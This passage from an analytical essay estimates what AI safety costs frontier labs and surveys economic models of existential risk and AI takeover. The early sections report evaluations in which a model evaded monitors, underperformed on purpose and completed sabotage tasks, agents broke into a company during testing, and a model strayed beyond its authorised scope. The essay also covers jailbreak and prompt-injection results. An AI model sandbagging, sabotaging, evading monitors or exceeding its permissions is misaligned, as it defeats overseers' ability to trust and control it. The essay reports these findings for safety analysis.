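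Advances in capability can also raise this tax. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a more efficient design in which part of the reasoning never appears in ordinary language. A lab that wants to read all of its model's reasoning can't use such designs. If one of them saves 20 percent of compute, that lab needs 25 percent more compute than a rival that uses it, even though the lab's own methods haven't changed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the first press report on the design had caused undue alarm.

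OpenAI accepts that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast gives the scores for control as 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks too. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

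OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop may have occurred because less of Astra's reasoning was visible to the monitors. Either way, the same monitor provides less protection on Astra than it did on the previous model, and restoring that protection would add to the alignment tax.

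### What the frontier cost in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Early in August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to attack well-defended systems on its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a response that delayed the company's research and training. OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then let that work resume gradually. It halted reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many workloads were waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments.

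A two-week pause is about 4 percent of a year. A lab that needed one in every six-month development cycle would lose about 8 percent of its time for that kind of training.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Monitoring half of all inference would therefore increase total inference compute by about 10 percent. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it added similar monitoring for customers' use of the model with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

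The system resembles Anthropic's cascade. Probes check every token, and increasingly expensive automated investigators examine whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the riskiest training runs and internal uses, but it now monitors everything Astra does with tools.

In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. While it remains shelved, the alignment tax on it as a product is total. Anthropic disclosed in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

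Governments can impose such costs too. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. The model returned worldwide on 1 July (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). The restriction resulted from a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, so spending less on safety would not have avoided the cost.

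### Whether the frontier tax rose

Anthropic's 1 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent measure different things, so they don't show that the fixed-capability tax fell while the frontier tax rose. Anthropic's figure is for customer traffic, where classifiers look for weapons questions in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's is for internal research, where investigators follow long sequences of actions by agents and look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards.

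The cost of the pauses is also hard to measure. Part of it came from adding protections that OpenAI had lacked, such as stronger isolation of its research systems, and that part won't recur in full unless the next model needs another rebuild. A strict test would compare the cost of keeping an older and a newer frontier model equally safe. Neither the monitoring figure nor the length of a pause provides that comparison.

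Some drawbacks of safety methods shrank even for the newest models. Anthropic's final classifier system used far less compute than the old one, even though it guarded a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent in OpenAI's own tests, which means failures became about 18 times rarer.

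The most plausible reading is that the tax for each familiar danger has been falling, both at the frontier and behind it, while more capable agents have brought new dangers that need their own protections. This fits Canale's result that a risk that looks small at first can come to dominate the total. At OpenAI, the total tax clearly rose in the summer of 2026. It is much less clear whether it rose across the industry, or whether it will stay high once the new protections mature.

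### Whether the cheaper methods spread

A lower tax helps only to the extent that developers adopt the method behind it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 assembled by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, including biological weapons and hacking.

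| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds and apply only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so a determined attacker might do better against all four.

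In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence, which developers have described publicly and already use in their products. The strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, but later adopters can skip much of the research. Even so, Grok improved in only one of five fields, biology, where expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5.

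The leaderboard measures protection but not spending, so it can't show why some developers lag. They may lack staff with the right experience, or they may see too little reward for the work even at a tax of 1 percent.

A developer that adopts one protection does not necessarily lead on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, but *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers who get 15 attempts succeed against it 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. The rate for Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was 20.8 percent, so Sol barely improved on this measure.

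## Growth models in which society accumulates safety technology

How much safety developers adopt depends on how much they must give up for it and how much they are willing to give up. Economists who study long-run growth theorize that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Their models usually have a single planner who decides how much of society's effort goes into raising consumption and how much into protection. In some of these models, protective ideas accumulate over time.

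### Why richer people pay more for safety

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks what happens to economic growth when new technologies can kill people as well as enrich them. In a preprint of the paper, Jones (2013) begins with a simple model that he compares to Russian roulette. Each generation either does research or stops. Research usually raises consumption by a proportion g, but with probability π it causes a disaster that kills the people who took the risk. Stopping is safe and leaves consumption where it is. Research is worth doing as long as, approximately,

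g > V × π/(1 − π),

where V is the value of a period of life as a multiple of consumption in that period. The higher V is, the more a disaster would destroy compared with what growth would add.

V depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Jones's formula, for any γ other than 1, is

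V = ū × c^(γ − 1) + 1/(1 − γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant that helps to set how good it is to be alive.

Take γ = 2 and suppose that V starts at 4. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much. A 1 percent rise in consumption is now twice as many dollars, so it is worth half as much as before. Being alive is worth about 12 percent more, because life is more comfortable. V therefore rises from 4 to 9, and another doubling of consumption raises it to 19. If research adds 2 percent to consumption and carries a 0.1 percent risk of disaster, society stops the research once consumption has roughly quadrupled.

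When γ is 0.5, extra consumption loses value so slowly that a 1 percent rise is worth more to a rich person than to a poor one. The value of being alive grows in the same proportion, so V stays at 2 however rich people get (Jones sets ū to zero in this case). A society that accepts a risk when it is poor will therefore always accept it.

### Research that saves lives

Research in the roulette model can only add to danger. Jones therefore builds a larger model in which scientists can also work on life-saving ideas, such as vaccines, airbags and filters for coal plants. The stock of these ideas, B, grows at the rate

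dB/dt = S^λ × B^φ,

where S is the number of scientists who work on them. The exponent λ measures how much extra scientists add, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so the stock can grow at a steady percentage rate only if the number of scientists keeps growing. Ideas for consumption goods follow the same equation, and neither kind goes out of date.

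The hazard rate in this model is a person's death rate,

δ = h^(−β),

where h is the amount of life-saving goods per person. It equals B^α multiplied by the share of people who make such goods. If B^α doubles, half as many workers can provide the same protection, so past research lowers the cost of safety just as it lowers an endogenous alignment tax.

The planner sets the ratio of workers in protection to workers in consumption at β × δ × V, where V is now the value of a person's whole remaining life relative to consumption. Better protection leaves fewer deaths to prevent, which lowers δ and therefore the ratio. Greater wealth raises V and therefore the ratio. If β is 0.25 and the output of both sectors doubles, δ falls by about 16 percent in the long run. With γ at 2, V doubles and the ratio rises by 68 percent. With γ at 1.1, V rises by only 7 percent and the ratio falls by about 10 percent.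 Society eventually moves nearly all its scientists and workers into protection if γ is above 1 + β, and gradually shifts them towards consumption if γ is below it.

Long-term survival depends on the sum of all future hazards. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year and falls by 2 percent each year, the sum is 0.1, and the chance of never suffering the disaster is about 90 percent. If it stays at 0.2 percent, the sum grows without limit and the disaster is certain to happen eventually. In Jones's larger model, the hazard falls exponentially for every value of γ, so the sum is always finite. His assumption that new consumption goods never add to the danger makes this result easier to get.

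Jones estimates β at about 0.29 from American trends in mortality and health spending, and cites other estimates of 0.10 to 0.25. These values put the dividing line for γ at about 1.3 or lower. Many economists put γ at 1.5 or above, though some studies suggest a value below 1. Health's share of American research spending also rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, a shift in the direction that a high γ implies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because health research includes work on cosmetic surgery and excludes work on safer highways, and the share may have risen for other reasons.

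If γ is high enough, the shift to safety substantially slows consumption growth. Across the parameter values that Jones considers plausible, long-run consumption growth averages 56 percent of the feasible rate and ranges from 33 to 79 percent.

### When a larger economy is more dangerous

Aschenbrenner applied a similar model to existential catastrophes. Inventors again choose between ordinary and safety technology, but, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, a larger economy now carries a greater annual risk if nothing else changes. A simple hazard function with this property is

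δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is consumption, H is the protection that safety technology provides, and k sets the scale. The exponent ε is the scale effect, or how strongly the size of the economy raises the danger. For the hazard to fall exponentially, β times the growth rate of H must exceed ε times the growth rate of C. If β is 0.5, ε is 1 and both C and H grow by 2 percent a year, the hazard rises by about 1 percent a year. If H grows by 6 percent instead, the hazard falls by about 1 percent a year.

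With moderate parameters, Aschenbrenner finds that the hazard first rises and then falls. He calls this a Kuznets curve, after a theory that inequality rises and later falls as a country develops. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", with the technology to destroy itself but not the wealth that would make it willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth then raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run, because society spends fewer years in danger before it turns to safety. But if the scale effect is large and the returns to research diminish rapidly, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to prevent.

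According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about his work, the philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument that the present danger is temporary. But he objects that Aschenbrenner makes consumption the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society could cut its consumption and still have the knowledge to make a dangerous virus.

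### When standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, tie the hazard to technology instead, and believe their model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They start with state hazard and leave policy out. Each level of technology has its own hazard, and the total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level. Suppose one stretch of development carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. The chance of a catastrophe is 18 percent if the world takes 40 years to cross it, and 9.5 percent if it takes 20. If progress stops halfway, the hazard continues indefinitely and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back to an earlier level doesn't help for long either. A world returned to 1924 might be safer at first, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

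This argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, because otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also requires protection to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and protection improves on a fixed schedule. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard is finite. If technology speeds up so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. AI could resemble this example if capability research accelerates and safety research does not.

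They then add a planner, who decides what fraction x of possible consumption society enjoys. Their equations are

C = A × x  and  δ = k × A^α × x^β.

In this model, society gets safety by consuming less than it could, for example by banning a risky product or paying to detect pandemics. There is no separate stock of safety ideas. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so a society could lower the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A while keeping consumption constant halves both x and the hazard.

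While society is poor, consumption is so valuable that the planner makes no sacrifices, x stays at 1, and the hazard rises with technology. After a turning point, the planner chooses x so that

C^(1 − γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is what a small proportional rise in consumption is worth, and the right side is what the extra danger costs. How δ behaves in the long run depends on γ.

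| γ | Worth of a proportional rise in consumption | Value of the future | Hazard in the long run | Long-term survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Shrinks towards zero | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Possible |
| Exactly 1 | Constant | Grows steadily | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Impossible |
| Below 1 | Grows | Grows at the same rate | Settles above zero | Impossible |

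When γ is exactly 1, the hazard approaches zero, but so slowly that its sum over time is still infinite. When γ is below 1, richer people value both the future and extra consumption more, in the same proportion. They give up a growing share of possible consumption for safety, but in the long run this only offsets the growing danger of their technology, so the hazard levels off above zero.

Faster growth now reduces risk in two ways besides shortening the time spent at each level. People sooner become rich enough to want strict safety policies. Expected growth also makes the future more valuable, so the planner protects it more carefully.

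Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when two superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war, and use a γ of 1.5 and technology growth of 2 percent a year. They set the present hazard at about 0.1 percent a year and choose the other parameters partly so that the hazard peaks around 2049. The chance of survival from 2024 onward is then about 65 percent. Advancing all technologies together by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions.

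### Danger from the advance itself

Moving quickly through dangerous levels of technology is less appealing if the danger comes from the advance itself. To model this "step hazard", Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time taken, so the total risk incurred in reaching a given level is unchanged. Doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41 percent if ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29 percent if ζ is 0.5. These figures assume that policy doesn't respond.

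When the planner does respond, faster progress leads to stricter precautions. A brief acceleration then lowers total risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β/(γ − 1),

provided that society has already begun to make sacrifices for safety. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. But this relaxation depends on an assumption that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses works that way, however many laboratories are active. Protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model exaggerates the savings from shared protection, and that acceleration could well raise risk in other plausible models.

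If all the danger is step hazard, stopping completely is the safest choice, since society never takes the remaining steps. Slowing down only delays those steps, so a slower pace and a permanent halt need different arguments.

State and step hazard can also occur together. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate can be finite if step hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Suppose that at 2 percent growth, state hazard totals 0.20 and step hazard totals 0.05, and that each doubling of growth halves the state total and doubles the step total. The combined hazard is then 0.25 at 2 percent growth, 0.20 at 4 percent and 0.25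 at 8 percent, so slowing down from 8 to 4 percent reduces the risk, but slowing down further to 2 percent raises it again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing about strict regulation sooner. 2PM therefore goes too far when it tells executives that risk "is outrun" and takes the paper as a case for speed in general.

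### When to stop AI and how much to spend

Jones later applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper on when AI progress should continue and when it should stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe his model as essentially another Russian roulette model. Each proportional advance carries the same risk however quickly it happens, so the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk, but it is best to halt at some level of technology.

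In the roulette formula from *Life and Growth*, the point at which society stops AI progress depends heavily on γ. Suppose each round of progress raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and V starts at 4. With γ at 2, society stops after eight rounds, when consumption has roughly doubled and the accumulated risk is about 8 percent. With γ at 1, it stops after 58 rounds, when consumption is about 250 times its original level and the accumulated risk is 44 percent. These odds are invented, and each generation in this version ignores the later ones. But both values of γ are within the range that economists take seriously, so the model can't determine when to stop without a much more precise estimate of γ.

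In a 2025 paper, Jones examined how much society should spend on reducing AI risk. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Jones asks, on the last page of the 2025 paper, whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, should fund safety research.

In the earlier *Life and Growth*, Jones uses a value of $125,000 for a year of life, about 3.5 times annual consumption per person of $36,000. At that ratio, a 1 percent chance of death is as bad for someone with 40 years left to live as losing 1.4 years of consumption, before any discounting of the future. That is the most such a person would pay to remove the risk entirely, and it equals 7 percent of consumption a year for 20 years. It counts only the lives of people alive today. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. If spending 5 percent of one year's consumption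 removed half the risk, the benefit would be 14 times the cost. If spending another 50 percent removed only a further tenth of the original risk, society shouldn't spend it, because the benefit would be about 14 percent of a year's consumption.

Actual spending has been tiny by this standard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They consider this a large underestimate of what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out both the consumption lost to regulation and the efforts that also prevent smaller disasters.

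### A planner without rivals

The planner in these models has no rival, so it gives up only consumption when it slows down or moves scientists into safety research. A lab in a race could also lose its lead, and greater wealth doesn't necessarily make that less frightening. In a draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that if racing raises consumption, racers eventually stop once they are rich enough. The outcome is still often inefficient, and racers may invest less in safety than a planner would.

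The planner also counts the whole loss from a catastrophe. A company bears only a small part of that loss, and a country cannot keep the benefit of safety research to itself. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh argues that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction because much of the benefit goes to other countries and future generations. With the parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and other things equal, a decision-maker who counts only a tenth of the value of the future accepts a hazard about six times as high as the planner does once both have begun to make sacrifices. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

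Growing wealth also changes behaviour slowly. In their simulation, the hazard eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI could go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything in 18 months. That would leave people little time to grow richer and more cautious, so any large shift towards safety in those months would have to come from a deliberate decision about how labs use their resources.

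## A frontier lab that builds a stock of safety knowledge

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this decision for a single lab. A government wants to promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the danger of catastrophe in any month, and a development deadline, which caps how late the lab may reach any level of capability. The deadline is there because a foreign rival could overtake a lab that waits too long. Whether the lab can meet both limits depends mostly on how much protection a month of safety research produces, which nobody knows.

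The paper is a single-author preprint and seems to have no published replies yet. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and then checked the output. The central result is simple enough to verify by hand.

### The equations

The model covers a takeoff period that begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The period ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

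The lab's compute, K, grows at a constant rate G whatever the lab does:

K = K₀ × e^(Gt).

In Gan's scenario, the lab's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold in 18 months. The lab uses a share x of its compute for capability research, a share s for safety research and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The safety share is an assumption, but it looks plausible. In a companion paper, Gan reports that safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, which would be a somewhat smaller share of all its compute.

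Capability rises each month by

Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

With ε at 0.5, a lab needs four times the research compute to double its research speed. The function φ(F) describes how much a model of capability F helps with research, and it grows tenfold over the period. An eightfold increase in compute makes research 2.8 times as fast and better models make it another ten times as fast, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The lab takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three to cover the second half. If it halves its research share, it finishes only four months later, in month 22 instead of month 18, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime.

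Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows each month by

Ṡ = σ(F) × y(s).

The yield σ (sigma) is the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent. It could change with capability, but Gan's main scenario keeps it constant. The multiplier y(s) adjusts for other shares:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05).

Half of the usual learning therefore needs no dedicated compute. A lab might learn that much by studying models it has already deployed. The other half comes from dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute to 10 percent speeds up learning by 21 percent, and putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

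The hazard rate combines capability, speed and knowledge:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of a system of capability F, and k(F) × Ḟ is the step hazard of advancing at speed Ḟ. Safety knowledge reduces both, halving them for every 0.69 added to S. With σ at 0.086, a month of research at the usual share removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year of research at that share adds 1.03 to S and cuts later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

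### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of tentative proposals for regulation. The post supposes that the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance might fall to about 40 percent. The post gives these figures "for the sake of example" and says that both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment are highly uncertain. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so Gan sets the deadline at 12 months of delay.

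Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so Gan works backwards from the 40 percent. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance corresponds to 0.511. Gan treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stands still and safety research continues at its usual share. The pause itself adds 0.018 of hazard. The year's research therefore has to shrink the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or 0.36 times its original size, which requires a σ of 0.086.

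So the factor of 0.36 is a guess about regulation, restated as a rate of learning. It may also overstate the effect of research. The AI Futures Project expected its rules to lower risk in other ways too, by encouraging companies to use safer but more expensive designs, pay for more monitoring and withdraw misaligned models. In Gan's calculation, the whole improvement comes from one year of safety research on 5 percent of a lab's compute.

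A direct measurement would need estimates of the hazard with and without a piece of research. The classifier tests described earlier count successful attacks, and nobody knows how to convert those into a monthly chance of losing control. The AI Futures Project points out that an existing risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative risk estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan notes that this is encouraging but doesn't give a regulator a number.

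### Whether the lab can keep both promises

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At full speed, the lab exceeds this ceiling after about 13 months. By the end, its hazard is 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed that high.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The lab must therefore build enough knowledge to divide the hazard by 57:

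S ≥ ln(57) ≈ 4.05.

That is about 5.8 halvings. With all its compute on safety, the lab learns at its fastest possible rate, 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months. The lab needs at least 17.2 months to make the final system meet the ceiling. It has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

This leaves some slack, but not much. If a is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of the assumed productivity, the lab needs at least 17.2/a months. That exceeds the 30 months allowed when a is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57. At half the assumed productivity, the lab would need at least 34.4 months, and no schedule could keep both promises. The government would have to allow at least 4.4 more months of delay or raise the ceiling to at least 0.082.

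Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success. Gan calculated the 17.2 months by assigning all compute to safety, which leaves none for building the final system, and by ignoring step hazard. So Gan also looks for a schedule that certainly works. In the one that comes closest to the minimum, the lab puts everything into safety for a year and then follows its original development path. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so research that used to take 50 percent of the total takes 12.5 percent, and safety gets the other 87.5 percent. The lab keeps both promises on this schedule if a is at least 0.69. The requirement is higher than 0.57 mainly because step hazard doubles the danger at the last milestone, which requires one more halving. Gan's results don't show whether some other schedule would work for values between 0.57 and 0.69.

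The ceiling protects people less than it appears to. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. A lab that complied with the ceiling would probably stay well below it for most of the period, because the early systems are much less dangerous. But a government that cares about the total risk would do better to cap the total directly.

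### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

The table below shows how much each assumption in Gan's formula matters. The first row is Gan's own result, and each of the other rows gives the minimum recalculated with one input changed.

| Assumption | Minimum time at the assumed productivity | Lowest productivity that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| Cap of 1 percent a month for each company | 19.3 months | 0.64 |
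| 25 percent risk at full speed, same ceiling | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| All safety learning needs dedicated compute | 10.5 months | 0.35 |
| Learning grows with the amount of safety compute | 12.5 months | 0.24 |
| Weaker returns to safety compute (a fourth root in place of the square root) | 30.2 months | 1.01 |

In the last row, perhaps the most worrying, a fourth root replaces the assumed square root in y(s), which puts both promises just out of reach even at the full assumed productivity. If extra compute does little for safety research, perhaps because researchers lack good ideas to test, a lab can't make up for lost time by diverting chips to it.

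The fifth row favours the lab. In Gan's main scenario, safety learning depends on the share of compute it receives, while capability research depends on the amount. If the lab keeps safety at 5 percent, safety learning is therefore no faster after compute has grown eightfold. Gan also tries a version in which that growth does speed up safety learning, and the lab could then meet the same ceiling even if its safety research were much less productive.

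The overall level of risk matters too. Some forecasts of AI takeover are far below 75 percent, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. In the paper, lowering the full-speed risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent and the government keeps the original ceiling, the promise is much easier to keep, as the third row shows.

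The threshold also depends on what low productivity is taken to mean. The 75 percent is the risk that remains after the lab's ordinary safety work. Gan calculates that 18 months of that work divides the final hazard by 4.7, from an unprotected state hazard of 2.82 to a protected one of 0.60. When Gan halves productivity, the unprotected hazard stays at 2.82 and the full-speed risk rises from 75 to 93.5 percent. Someone who trusts the 75 percent more than the 2.82 would instead conclude that the systems are less dangerous before any safety work, which would put the threshold at about 0.45.

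A slower takeoff changes these results less. If the period lasts 36 months at full speed and Gan refits everything else to the same judgments, the minimum is 0.50 and the schedule that begins with a year of safety research needs 0.59.

The table doesn't show the effect of assuming that knowledge reduces every danger in the same proportion. Suppose that a tenth of the final system's hazard comes from a failure that the research doesn't address. Even perfect protection against everything else would cut the total only tenfold, far short of the required factor of 57. The same problem arises in Canale's result, where a neglected risk eventually dominates.

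### What a month of delay is worth

A lab that stops developing for a month and continues its safety research gains knowledge that protects everything it builds later. It also spends another month exposed to the system it already has. Gan puts the two effects in one formula:

value of a month = m × A − w.

Here m is the knowledge that the month adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. The formula assumes that the lab then follows the path it would have taken anyway, only later.

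At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002. Taking the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. If the lab also moves its idle research compute into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.255.

Around month 15, in the middle of the capability range, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.090 of the hazard ahead, but waiting adds 0.053. The net gain is about a third of what it was at the start. From about month 16, the net gain is negative, because the lab already has a dangerous system and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

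These figures count only the danger before top-expert-dominating AI arrives. Gan assumes the danger ends then, for example because such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. If the danger continued, A would be larger and a late month of research would be worth more.

Delay can add risk even when safety research is productive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on competing labs, gives a case where every system is equally dangerous and advancing adds no danger of its own. The lab's knowledge keeps growing, but it has nothing worse ahead to prepare for, so taking longer only lengthens its exposure. In the main scenario, delay is worthwhile because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

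### When safety research yields nothing

If research adds no knowledge, m is zero and the value of a month is −w. Waiting then only adds exposure. The same holds for a lab that slows down without stopping. With S stuck at zero, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

The first integral is the state hazard, which grows as the lab slows down, but the second, the step hazard, does not. In Gan's scenario, each contributes 0.693 at full speed, half of the total of 1.386. If the lab takes twice as long at every level, the state hazard doubles to 1.386 and the step hazard stays at 0.693. The total rises to 2.079, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 87.5 percent.

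Gan tests this with an AI Futures Project proposal that sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In Gan's version, capability research gets only 7.7 percent of compute, and the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research does nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. This increase is smaller than in the example above because growing compute lets the lab move faster later, so most of the extra time falls in the early, less dangerous months. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the same rule lowers the risk by 15 percentage points.

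A complete pause near the start can reduce risk even if the lab learns nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the lab waits but removes 0.201 later, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A 12-month pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe.

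This benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case with ζ above 1, catching up quickly could add more risk than it avoids. A lab that can't turn time into safety knowledge would then be relying on the haste that pauses are supposed to prevent.

### When old knowledge protects new systems poorly

So far, everything that the lab learns about an early system has protected later ones just as well. To relax this assumption, Gan adds a loss term:

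Ṡ = σ(F) × y(s) − d × Ḟ × S.

The lab loses safety knowledge faster when capability advances faster, and the loss stops when development stops. When capability rises by ΔF, a share e^(−d × ΔF) of existing knowledge still applies. With d at 0.69, half of what the lab knows at the start still applies at the end.

Losing half the knowledge removes more than half the protection, because hazard falls exponentially with S. If the lab spends the first year entirely on safety, it adds about 2.83 to S and divides later hazard by 17. If half of that is out of date by the time the final system arrives, the remaining 1.41 divides the hazard by only 4.1, the square root of 17.

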